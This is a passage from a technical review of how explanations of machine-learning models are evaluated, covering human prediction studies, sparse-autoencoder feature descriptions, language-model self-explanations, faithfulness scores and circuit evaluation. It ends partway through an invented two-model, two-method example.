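With GradCAM, people correctly predicted the husky classifier's output on 84.1 per cent of images in the last cycle, against 62.9 per cent without explanations. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image the model uses, but not which property of that part matters. If it marks the ears of both kinds of fox, a person still doesn't know whether the model uses their shape, their colour or something else. Heatmaps were also less useful when the regions they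 marked looked similar in the two classes, which supports this explanation. However, the tasks used different classifiers as well as different images, so the images may not be the only reason for the failure.

They also compared utility with deletion scores and found no sign that methods with better deletion scores were more useful. If anything, they were less useful. The deletion scores could still be right, since a heatmap can describe the model accurately without people being able to learn from it. But a good deletion score can't replace a test with people.

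A gain over both control groups doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful because, as with AXE, a feature can predict the output even if the model doesn't use it. If the husky classifier relied on snow but the heatmaps marked pine trees that appeared in most of the snowy photographs, people would predict quite well. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) repeats a suggestion that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, with people or language models making the predictions. In the husky example, that suggestion holds only while snow and trees occur together. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that language models used in place of people can bypass the explanation.

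### Predicting the effect of a change

Photographs with snow but no trees would reveal the mistake, which is a reason to ask people about changed inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this *counterfactual simulation*. In their version, participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and say what would have to change to get a different output. Plumb and colleagues' house-price task worked this way. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead showed participants a changed input and asked what the model would output. The change altered the model's prediction half the time, so always answering "no change" would score 50 per cent.

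They used this task and forward simulation to compare five explanation methods. One set of models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from tabular data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Besides LIME, the methods were:

- *Anchor*, which gives a rule that makes the prediction very likely whenever it applies.
- *Decision Boundary*, which shows a series of small edits that reverse the prediction.
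- *Prototype*, which shows the most similar of a set of stored examples.
- *Composite*, which combines the other four.

The participants were 32 students, some of whom took part twice. They made predictions first without explanations, and then again for the same inputs after seeing explanations. In forward simulation, Hase and Bansal explained only the learning examples, not the test inputs, and the model was wrong on half the inputs. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns of results combine both tasks, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

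| Method | Film reviews | Income data | Forward simulation | Changed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| *Accuracy before explanations* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

Only the two results with an asterisk are statistically significant, and the uncertainty is about 8 to 13 points either way. Even these two are modest evidence, because the table contains 20 overlapping comparisons and about one in 20 would pass the usual threshold by chance. Colin and colleagues also object that the same people always saw the unexplained version first, so practice could account for some of the gains. But most of the changes are small, which suggests that practice had little effect.

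The Prototype result is harder to compare with the others because this method is itself a neural network, so both $E$ and $f$ differ in its row. The 9.5-point gain compares predictions of the same network before and after explanations, but comparing that gain with LIME's also means comparing two models.

Participants' mistakes show what some explanations left out. For one positive review, Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for the prediction. Participants then had to predict the output after "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed. Anchor's rule dealt with sufficiency but not comprehensiveness, so it didn't help them predict the output once "bittersweet" was gone. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were right.

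### Simple and visible models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used forward simulation to test whether simple, visible models are easier to understand. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. For the typical apartments, the two models gave the same predictions after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so better predictions can't explain any difference between the groups.

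This design combines both families of tests. Changing the number of features changes $f$. Showing or hiding the coefficients changes only what people learn about $f$, so the coefficients act as the explanation.

| Experiment | Participants | Groups | Predicting the model | Correcting an overpriced apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Two or eight features, visible or hidden; a fifth group had no model | Best with two visible features | Worse with visible coefficients |
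| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices divided by ten | Best with two visible features | Worse with visible coefficients |
| 3 | 999 | The same four models; a fifth group saw the predictions labelled as a human expert's | Not tested | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Two features, visible or hidden, with or without a warning | Not tested | Worse with visible coefficients, but only without the warning |

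Each group had 247 to 256 people in the first experiment, 147 to 152 in the second, and 195 to 202 in the other two. In the first experiment, seeing a model's coefficients helped people predict the model only when there were few coefficients. The group that saw the two-feature model's coefficients predicted it best, and its advantage over the other groups was about 12 times the standard error. The group that saw the eight-feature model's coefficients did worst, behind even the group that used the eight-feature model without seeing its coefficients.

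Better understanding in this sense didn't lead to better decisions. On typical apartments, people would have been more accurate if they had adopted the model's price. But people who saw the simple, visible model followed its predictions no more closely than people given an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden.

### Noticing the model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though they might have used the coefficients to work out why it was too high.

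One possible reason is that participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price, so those who guessed well already had a high number in mind. This can't be the whole reason, because the fourth experiment left out the guess and visible coefficients still led to worse corrections. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a warning about the layout, the difference was no longer significant.

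This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a warning would help anyone who had missed the layout for any reason. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible coefficients no longer made a significant difference. This also suggests that looking at the apartment first helps.

People predicted the two-feature model with visible coefficients best, but they were better at correcting a serious mistake when that model's coefficients were hidden. Experimenters therefore have to choose a task that matches the reason for wanting an interpretable model.

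Researchers can also use mistakes to compare explanation methods. In a task from *HIVE* (2021), people see four predictions for one image, each with its own explanation, and pick the correct prediction. Showing four at once reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to accept a prediction because it comes with an explanation. But the task scores people against the true label, not the model's behaviour. A bird classifier might use the right part of the wing and still confuse two species. A faithful heatmap for the wrong species would then look sensible, and people would fail the task even though the explanation method worked.

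### Choosing the image that activates a unit

Experimenters can also test how well people understand a single unit inside a network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that hardly activate it. Participants then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought activated the unit more, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The study covered 767 units from nine image models and had over 1,900 participants. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

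With real photographs as examples, people scored about 80 per cent for all nine models. They did not score significantly higher for any model than for GoogLeNet, a small network from almost a decade earlier. The models ranged from 6.8 to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images and others on about 1 million. Their accuracy on ImageNet ranged from roughly 60 to 85 per cent, but people's scores did not rise with it. People also didn't score higher for models whose mistakes were more like their own, which is further evidence that error consistency measures something other than interpretability.

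Zimmermann and colleagues also kept each model fixed and replaced the real example photographs with synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Scores were lower with the synthetic images for every model. The same task was therefore used to compare both models and explanation methods.

The score of 80 per cent makes the units look easier to understand than they are, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's responses. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs. Scores fell sharply when the examples were real photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, but understood much less about its ordinary behaviour.

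Another problem is that people can choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to, by ruling out the photograph that resembles the weakly activating examples. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) showed this by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which contain almost no information about what activates it. People still chose correctly in 60.0 per cent of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for the transformer ViT-B/32.

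In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 per cent. Subtracting the new baselines leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order. This reversal depends on the method of correction, since dividing each gain by the largest possible gain, from the baseline to 100 per cent, gives about 57 per cent for both. The control shows that raw scores from this task aren't comparable between models, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.

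### Pointing at and describing features

The 2026 team therefore designed two tasks in which participants did not have to choose between two photographs. They also stopped testing single units, which often respond to several unrelated things. For each model they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, an additional network that expresses the model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions out of thousands. They treated each direction as a *feature* with one meaning. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they selected the three features that mattered most for the model's classification.

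Participants saw a synthetic image for the feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps of where it is active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The team used a separate model that compares text with images to score how well the descriptions matched the activating images, and also scored how much different people's descriptions agreed.

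About 440 people took part, and the analysis uses about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks. All six models were vision transformers. Two were *supervised* models, trained on labelled images, and four were *foundation models*, trained for general use on images alone or on images with text. The table lists the models by their score for clicking, where 50 is chance.

| Model | Training | Clicking | Descriptions match images | Descriptions agree | Confidence (1–5) |
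|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on all three measures of understanding. Features that were active in small, compact regions were easier to understand. Ranking the models by average compactness gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their scores.

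Six models are too few to support the team's conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to performance. With six models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant, and the correlation between segmentation performance (dividing an image into its objects) and how well descriptions matched the images was −0.77. The study could therefore have missed a real trade-off. The images also came from ImageNet, a collection organised by named categories, which may favour models that learned from labels.

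The clicking score has its own weakness, because the right answer is itself a heatmap. The team repeated the scoring with a second heatmap method and got broadly the same order of models, so the result doesn't depend on one method. But chance in this score corresponds to the average activity in the image, so a person who clicked on the main object might beat chance without understanding the feature. As with forward simulation, testing a group that clicked without seeing any examples would measure the size of this advantage.

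### What ratings measure

The quickest experiment is to ask people how clear or convincing they find an explanation. The Consensus user study did this with pairs of heatmaps. Because raters don't see how the model reached its decision, their ratings measure plausibility, even when they are asked about the model's reasoning.

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" For film reviews, LIME got the highest average rating, 4.78, but improved the accuracy of people's predictions by only 1 percentage point. When people predicted the output for a changed input, higher ratings didn't reliably go with correct answers. On the reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The upper end of that range would be a useful effect,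 so the experiment doesn't rule out a link between ratings and understanding, but it gives no reason to rely on one.

People's confidence in their own understanding can mislead in the same way. Of the six vision transformers, people were most confident in their understanding of DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features and agreed least about what those features were.

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, kept human ratings separate from tests of faithfulness. Their method finds the most influential units in an image classifier and has a language model turn descriptions of those units into text. Ten people rated these explanations alongside text from two other systems, one of which captions images without using the classifier. Its captions were rated the easiest to understand, at 4.32 out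 of 5 against 3.71 for the new method, but the least convincing. Wojciechowski and colleagues note that even the answers to the question about insight into the decision reflect people's opinions, not faithfulness.

To test faithfulness, people covered the parts of each image that the explanation mentioned, and the classifier was then run again. Its prediction changed for 88 per cent of images with the new method and 50 per cent with the captions. The captions could reach 50 per cent without any access to the classifier because they usually mention the main object, and covering it is likely to change the prediction.

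In another test, people read an explanation and picked the units it seemed to refer to from a list of descriptions. Switching those units off changed the prediction in 66 per cent of cases with the new method and 20 per cent with the captions. The new method had an advantage because its explanations came from the same list of descriptions. Both tests depend on people's choices, but the classifier's response determines the score, so an explanation can't do well merely by sounding right.

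## Models that explain themselves, and descriptions of their internal parts

A method test keeps the model fixed and varies the explanation method. This isn't possible for models with a built-in explanation method, because changing the method changes the model. Li and colleagues call these models *self-interpretable* and treat them as a special case. They write that the explanation is "without doubt trustworthy" if the model bases its decision on it. Shortly afterwards, they call the explanations of all self-interpretable models trustworthy, without this condition. But the claim depends on the condition, and whether a model meets it depends on what counts as the explanation.

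### Built-in explanations

A *neural additive model*, one of Li and colleagues' examples, has a small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

$$f(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

The explanation is the list of contributions $f_j(x_j)$. For one house, the model might start from $200,000, add $120,000 for the floor area and $30,000 for the bathrooms, and predict $350,000. The model computes exactly this sum, so the claim holds for the contributions shown.

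An additive model's explanation is exact for the model's own predictions, but it establishes little beyond them. In a house-price model, adding $50,000 to every value of the floor-area curve and subtracting it from every value of the bathroom curve changes the contributions but not the predictions. Designers therefore need a convention, such as making each curve average zero over the data. Models can differ more when features are correlated. If two features always have the same value in the data, $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ give the same predictions there, though the first ignores $x_2$. Each model's explanation is exact, but neither shows which feature matters in the housing market.

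A *prototype network* for birds compares parts of a photograph with stored examples and adds up the weighted similarities. It can display a patch of the photograph beside the stored patch it resembles. The similarity does affect the decision, but the network computes it from internal activity, and the display doesn't show which property made the two patches similar. A person who sees two striped wings will probably think of the stripes, though the network may have responded to the colour or the lighting. To check, an experimenter could change only the stripes and see whether the similarity falls. Colin and colleagues suspected the same gap in their fox task, in which a heatmap showed people where to look but not what to look for.

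In a concept-based network, an early stage gives each photograph a value for named concepts such as "red wing", and a later stage uses only these values to decide the species. Suppose two species both have red wings, and the early stage gives about 0.91 for one and 0.99 for the other. The later stage can separate them with a cut-off at 0.95. The display reads "red wing" for both, and the decision does depend on that value, but having red wings does not distinguish the two species. Researchers call this *leakage*. It is similar to what happened in the text models, where the positions of the words a selector picked encoded its decision.

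Rounding the concept values to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in this example, and the network could no longer tell the species apart. But a loss of accuracy after rounding doesn't prove leakage, because a value of 0.6 may just mean that the wing is blurred. So for prototype and concept-based networks, Li and colleagues' claim covers the numbers the model uses but not the meaning people read into them. Whether the names are right has to be tested separately.

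### Language models that give their reasons

When a language model explains its own answer in words, nothing guarantees that the explanation describes how the model reached the answer, even though the same network produced both. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, call these accounts *self-explanations*, which include step-by-step reasoning, lists of important words and claims about what would have changed the answer. They argue that the way developers train language models favours plausibility over faithfulness, and note that the field has no agreed measure of faithfulness for self-explanations.

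In one example, a model has to judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. It chooses option B, "plausible", and explains that throw-ins are common in football. When the two options are swapped, it chooses B again, which now means "implausible", and explains that midfielders don't usually take throw-ins. The order of the options seems to have decided the answer, but neither explanation mentions it.

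This finding concerns both the explanation and the model. If the explanation included the model's preference for option B, it would be faithful, but the model would still answer badly. If the model stopped favouring option B, an explanation about football might become accurate even if the model were no better at explaining itself. A single faithfulness score can't distinguish these changes.

Another group of tests alters the explanation. In *early answering*, the experimenter cuts off a model's step-by-step reasoning at different points and asks for the answer each time. If the answer rarely changes, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a sign of reasoning after the fact, which can be unfaithful in more ways. But an unchanged answer is only indirect evidence of unfaithfulness, since an explanation given after a decision can still be accurate.

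Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared three scores for explanations that a model writes after answering:

- *Counterfactual faithfulness* (CFF) inserts words into the question to try to change the answer. The explanation fails if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the inserted word.
- *CC-SHAP* computes SHAP values for the input words, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and measures how similar they are.
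- *Causal faithfulness* (CaF), their own score, makes a similar comparison using the model's internal states.

To compute CaF, they replace some words so that the correct answer changes. They then run the model on the altered question and restore its internal states from the original run, one at a time. The more a restored state raises the probability of the original output, the more it matters. This gives one table of effects for the answer, $C_a$, and one for the explanation, $C_e$, and the score is their cosine similarity:

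$$\mathrm{CaF} = \frac{C_a \cdot C_e}{\lVert C_a\rVert\,\lVert C_e\rVert}$$

The table shows the scores, multiplied by 100, for six versions of the language model Gemma 2 on a set of common-sense questions. The "chat" versions have extra training to follow instructions.

| Model | CFF | CC-SHAP | CaF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 14 | 62 | 13 |
| 2B chat | 57 | 74 | 25 |
| 9B | 20 | 35 | 18 |
| 9B chat | 57 | 89 | 39 |
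| 27B | 20 | 40 | 34 |
| 27B chat | 59 | 15 | 37 |

The largest chat model comes first by CFF, last by CC-SHAP and second by CaF. The rankings differ partly because the scores measure different things. CFF counts an explanation as faithful if the inserted words fail to change the answer, so a model that ignores such words does well whatever it writes. CaF measures whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same internal states, but not whether the explanation is true, since it could depend on those states and still describe their role wrongly.

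Yeo and colleagues conclude from CaF that chat models give more faithful explanations than the other models. But they put three worked examples in the other models' prompts and none in the chat models' prompts, which may account for some of the difference.

### Separating the explainer from the model it explains

A language model can also explain a different language model, so researchers can vary the explainer while keeping the target model fixed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer had to predict whether the target model's answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. The researchers checked each prediction by removing the hint and running the target model again.

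| Target model | Qwen3-8B as trained explainer | Llama-3.1-8B as trained explainer | The target itself, without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7% | 63.8% | 8.1% |

Each score is the share of predictions that were right about both the change and the resulting answer. The target is the same within each row, so comparing scores in a row is a method test. Comparing rows is less informative because the two targets received differently worded hints.

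The untrained score of 8.9 per cent is hard to explain. The hint made no difference to roughly half the answers, and untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time, so it should have been right more often. A score that covers only whether the answer changes is probably a better guide. This score, the average of F1 over the two outcomes, rose from 44.4 to 87.0 with training. Always predicting "no change" would score about 33.

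Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, which Li, Guo and colleagues attribute to *privileged access* to its own workings. However, the trained explainer is a modified copy of the target, so it is not strictly explaining itself. In a related experiment on describing the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, the older Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B, so internal activity similar to the target's may be enough.

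The training examples came from the same procedure as the test. The result shows that a model can learn to report the effect of a hint, but it might still fail to report the effect of the order of the options.

A more general test would check whatever an explanation implies about behaviour. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language model that explains a separate game-playing program. An evaluator uses each explanation to make five predictions about what the program will do after a specified change to the game. The experimenters make the changes and run the program, and the score is the share of correct predictions. The evaluator is also a language model, but the program's actions determine whether each prediction is right.

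Over 41 scenarios, explanations from a language model without extra tools scored 0.14 for faithfulness and 0.99 for fluency. For faithfulness, the strongest existing approach scored 0.20, and Kim and colleagues' method, FAX, scored 0.46. FAX splits a draft explanation into claims, tests doubtful ones by changing the game and running the program, and removes those that fail. When the language model reflected on its draft without running these tests, it scored only 0.18.

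FAX's checks resemble the test used to score it, which may give it an advantage. The evaluator also writes different predictions for each explanation, so an explanation with a few simple claims may get an easier test. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading the score alongside a rating of how informative the explanation is. FAX scored 0.90 on that rating, the same as a similar system without the checks, so its higher score on the test doesn't seem to come from leaving things out.

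Experimenters could apply the same scoring to self-explanations by deriving new questions from an explanation and asking the model those questions. A high score would show that the explanation predicts the model's behaviour. As with AXE, the explanation could still cite a factor that only accompanies the real cause.

### Written descriptions of neurons and features

Language models also describe the internal parts of other networks, which can have far too many parts for people to describe by hand. The parts are usually neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A standard sparse autoencoder turns the network's internal activity $x$ into feature values $h$ and uses them to compute a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

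$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second keeps most features inactive at any one time.

The usual procedure for describing and scoring a feature is as follows:

1. The experimenter runs the network on a large collection of text and finds the passages in which the feature is most active.
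2. A language model, the *describer*, reads these passages and writes a short description, such as "references to cooking".
3. Another language model, or the same one in a new role, acts as the *scorer*. It sees the description and new passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature.
4. The experimenter compares these predictions with the feature's real activity.

A common version of the score, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses, is the share of correct predictions over $M$ passages:

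$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Here $y_m$ records whether the feature is active in passage $m$, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the scorer's prediction.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses this kind of score to compare models. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description and then used it to classify 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron. The sparse model scored 0.866, against 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.667 for a dense model of the same width. Guessing would score 0.5. This is a model test because the pipeline was the same for every model. It measures how easily a language model can describe single neurons, the same limited sense of interpretability as in Network Dissection.

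A description can get a high score without being precise. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "Paris" and the describer writes "French cities". The scorer will correctly accept all ten passages that mention Paris and reject ten random passages, because few random passages mention any French city. The description gets a perfect score, although a passage about Lyon would show that it is too broad.

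A low score is just as ambiguous, because any part of the procedure could have caused it.

| Part | How it can lower the score |
|---|---|
| Feature | It responds to several unrelated things, or to something hard to put into words |
| Describer | It misses the pattern in the passages |
| Scorer | It misunderstands or misapplies a good description |
| Sampling | The passages for the description or the test are unrepresentative |

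The choice of test examples affects scores even when the rest of the procedure works. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on randomly chosen passages than on a mixture of random and strongly activating ones. Zimmermann and colleagues saw a similar drop when they tested people with less extreme images. The autoencoder's features still scored higher than the baselines on random passages, especially in the early layers, so their advantage didn't come only from the choice of passages.

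Li, Guo and colleagues trained a model to describe features directly from their internal representation. A language model then scored each description against an existing label that an automated procedure had written. To find out where low scores came from, the researchers examined by hand 100 descriptions that had scored 0.

| Main cause of the zero | Share |
|---|---|
| The existing label was vague or wrong | 43.5% |
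| The explainer was wrong | 27% |
| The feature was active too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| The judge was wrong | 11% |

One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, but the existing label was for technical terms about computation.

Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that automated scores may therefore understate how good the explainer is. Zeros alone don't show this, because the explainer learned from labels of the same kind and may sometimes get full marks for repeating a bad one. A check of high-scoring descriptions would show how often this happens. Li, Guo and colleagues also count the rare features as a kind of explainer error, which would raise the explainer's share from 27 to 45 per cent.

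### How much the score varies with the pipeline

Any of these choices could also affect comparisons between published scores. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied four of them: the collection of text, the random draw of passages, the describer and the wording of the description. They used about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four kinds of score:

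- *Simulation* has the scorer predict the feature's activity at each word, and correlates the predictions with the real activity.
- *Detection* has it pick out the passages that activate the feature.
- *Fuzzing* has it judge whether marked words are the ones that activate the feature.
- *Purity* measures whether high activity occurs only with the described concept.

They measured reliability with the *intraclass correlation coefficient*:

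$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The between-feature variance $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ reflects lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ measures how much a feature's score varies when the pipeline changes. An ICC of at least 0.75 counts as good and one below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Each cell gives the result for Pythia, then Apertus.

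| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Describer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description hardly affected its simulation or detection scores, but drawing a new random sample from the same text changed which features scored well. Scores can reasonably differ between collections of text, since a feature for computer code may have little to respond to in Wikipedia. That is less likely to explain the poor agreement between scores on the Pile and C4, which both contain a lot of general web text.

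Together, the pipeline choices accounted for more variance than the type of autoencoder did, for every score and both models. The type of autoencoder had its largest share, 11 per cent, in the detection score on Apertus, where the collection of text accounted for 50 per cent. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences between papers may reflect their pipelines and not their autoencoders.

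Random draws are a serious problem when choosing individual features, but less of one when comparing averages. If a new draw typically moves each feature's score by 0.2, and the movements are independent, the average over 250 features moves by only about $0.2/\sqrt{250} \approx 0.013$. But a different collection of text can shift all the features' scores together. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections, though average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. The study is therefore strong evidence against comparing averages from different collections of text, but weaker evidence against a comparison like the one in *Sparse Transformer*, where the pipeline stays the same. It used one scorer throughout, so it doesn't measure how much variation the choice of scorer adds.

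### Good descriptions of random networks

Even a reliable score may not measure what researchers want to know. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They used the random copies to check whether high description scores depend on anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues had previously used random weights to check heatmaps.

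In many settings, the fuzzing scores did not clearly separate trained networks from random ones. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, and the gap was wider for small models. A control version that gave every occurrence of a word a new random code at the input scored close to chance.

The descriptions of the random networks may be accurate. A random network still receives the same code every time the word "bank" occurs, and may carry enough of that code through its layers for a feature to respond only to "bank". The description "the word bank" would then be correct and easy to score. In the control, the code for "bank" changes every time, so there is no such pattern to describe.

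Heap and colleagues found evidence for this account by measuring how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth. In the trained networks, activity spread over more words in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. The description score did not reflect this difference between the networks.

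Fuzzing was also the score that van der Ben and colleagues found unreliable under every change, so noise could have hidden part of a real gap. But the control scored clearly lower, and Heap and colleagues report similar results with detection. A high description score shows that a language model can put a feature's activity into words, but not that the feature was learned or that the network uses it. Reporting a randomised copy's score alongside the original's would at least show how much of the score requires training.

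### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

A circuit makes a stronger claim than a description, because it is supposed to contain the parts that produce a behaviour. Researchers usually test it by switching off the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour survives. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether this works for the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Writing $\hat{y}_C(x)$ for the circuit's answer, $\hat{y}_M(x)$ for the full model's and $y(x)$ for the correct one, they computed two rates of agreement:

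$$A_{\text{ok}} = P\big(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y\big), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P\big(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \neq y\big)$$

Their main task uses sentences such as "Anna and Tom arrived, and Tom gave the keys to", where the next word should be "Anna". They tested four circuits for the language model GPT-2 small, one found by hand and three by automated methods. For the results in the table, the parts of the model outside the circuit stay at their average activity.

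| Circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 attention heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The circuit found by hand also reproduced about 96 per cent of the model's average preference for the correct name, so the usual measure does not reveal a problem. The average hides the model's mistakes because there were only 884 in 100,000 sentences. Based on these figures, the circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8 per cent of all sentences. A rule that always gave the correct name would agree on 99.1 per cent without describing the model at all. Although the circuit may be a good account of how to do the task, it poorly explains why this model fails.

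Not every circuit shows this gap. On a task about completing Python documentation, the EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4 per cent of the model's mistakes and 65.6 per cent of its correct answers. When Zhang, Geng and colleagues filled in the missing activity from other prompts, the hand-found circuit for that task had a gap of only 8 points, but mainly because its agreement on correct answers had fallen from 77.1 to 47.2 per cent. Evaluations should therefore report both rates, since a small gap can mean that the circuit does badly on both.

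Mistakes may also be harder to reproduce because they are often close calls, where a small change can reverse the answer. Comparing mistakes with correct answers that were equally close removed some of the gaps on multiple-choice science questions, but not those on the task with names.

The hand-found circuit for that task includes each attention head only at particular positions in the sentence. Zhang, Geng and colleagues added 63 more pairs of a head and a position. On new sentences, the circuit's agreement with the model on its mistakes rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on mistakes to at most 41.3 per cent, and making the circuit favour the wrong name more often raised it to 20.4 per cent. The added heads therefore seem to carry information about which sentences the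 model gets wrong.

Part of that information comes from the object in the sentence. With the added heads, the circuit had newly reproduced 137 mistakes. When the team replaced what those heads read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack", the circuit went back to the correct name in 107 of those cases. Someone who had only the original circuit would have no reason to suspect that the object mattered.

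The repaired circuit has more than three times as many of these pairs. If we compared the circuits by size, we would therefore rate the original as easier to understand, even though it leaves out the parts responsible for most of the model's mistakes.

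## Designing a study that keeps the two questions apart

A study can compare both explanation methods and models if it applies every method to every model and reports each combination separately. An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong otherwise.

### Two models and two methods

Suppose two image classifiers name the animal in a photograph. Model A uses the animal, and model B uses the background. Explanation method M is faithful, so its heatmap marks whatever the classifier used. Method E marks the most prominent object regardless of what the classifier used. For each pairing of model and method, a researcher computes the heatmap's overlap with a hand-drawn outline of the animal. The researcher also runs a deletion test and computes the average fall in probability, minus the average fall for a random ranking.

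| Model and method | Overlap with the animal | Deletion score above a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A with M | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| B with M | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A with E | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| B with E | 0.65 | 0.05 |

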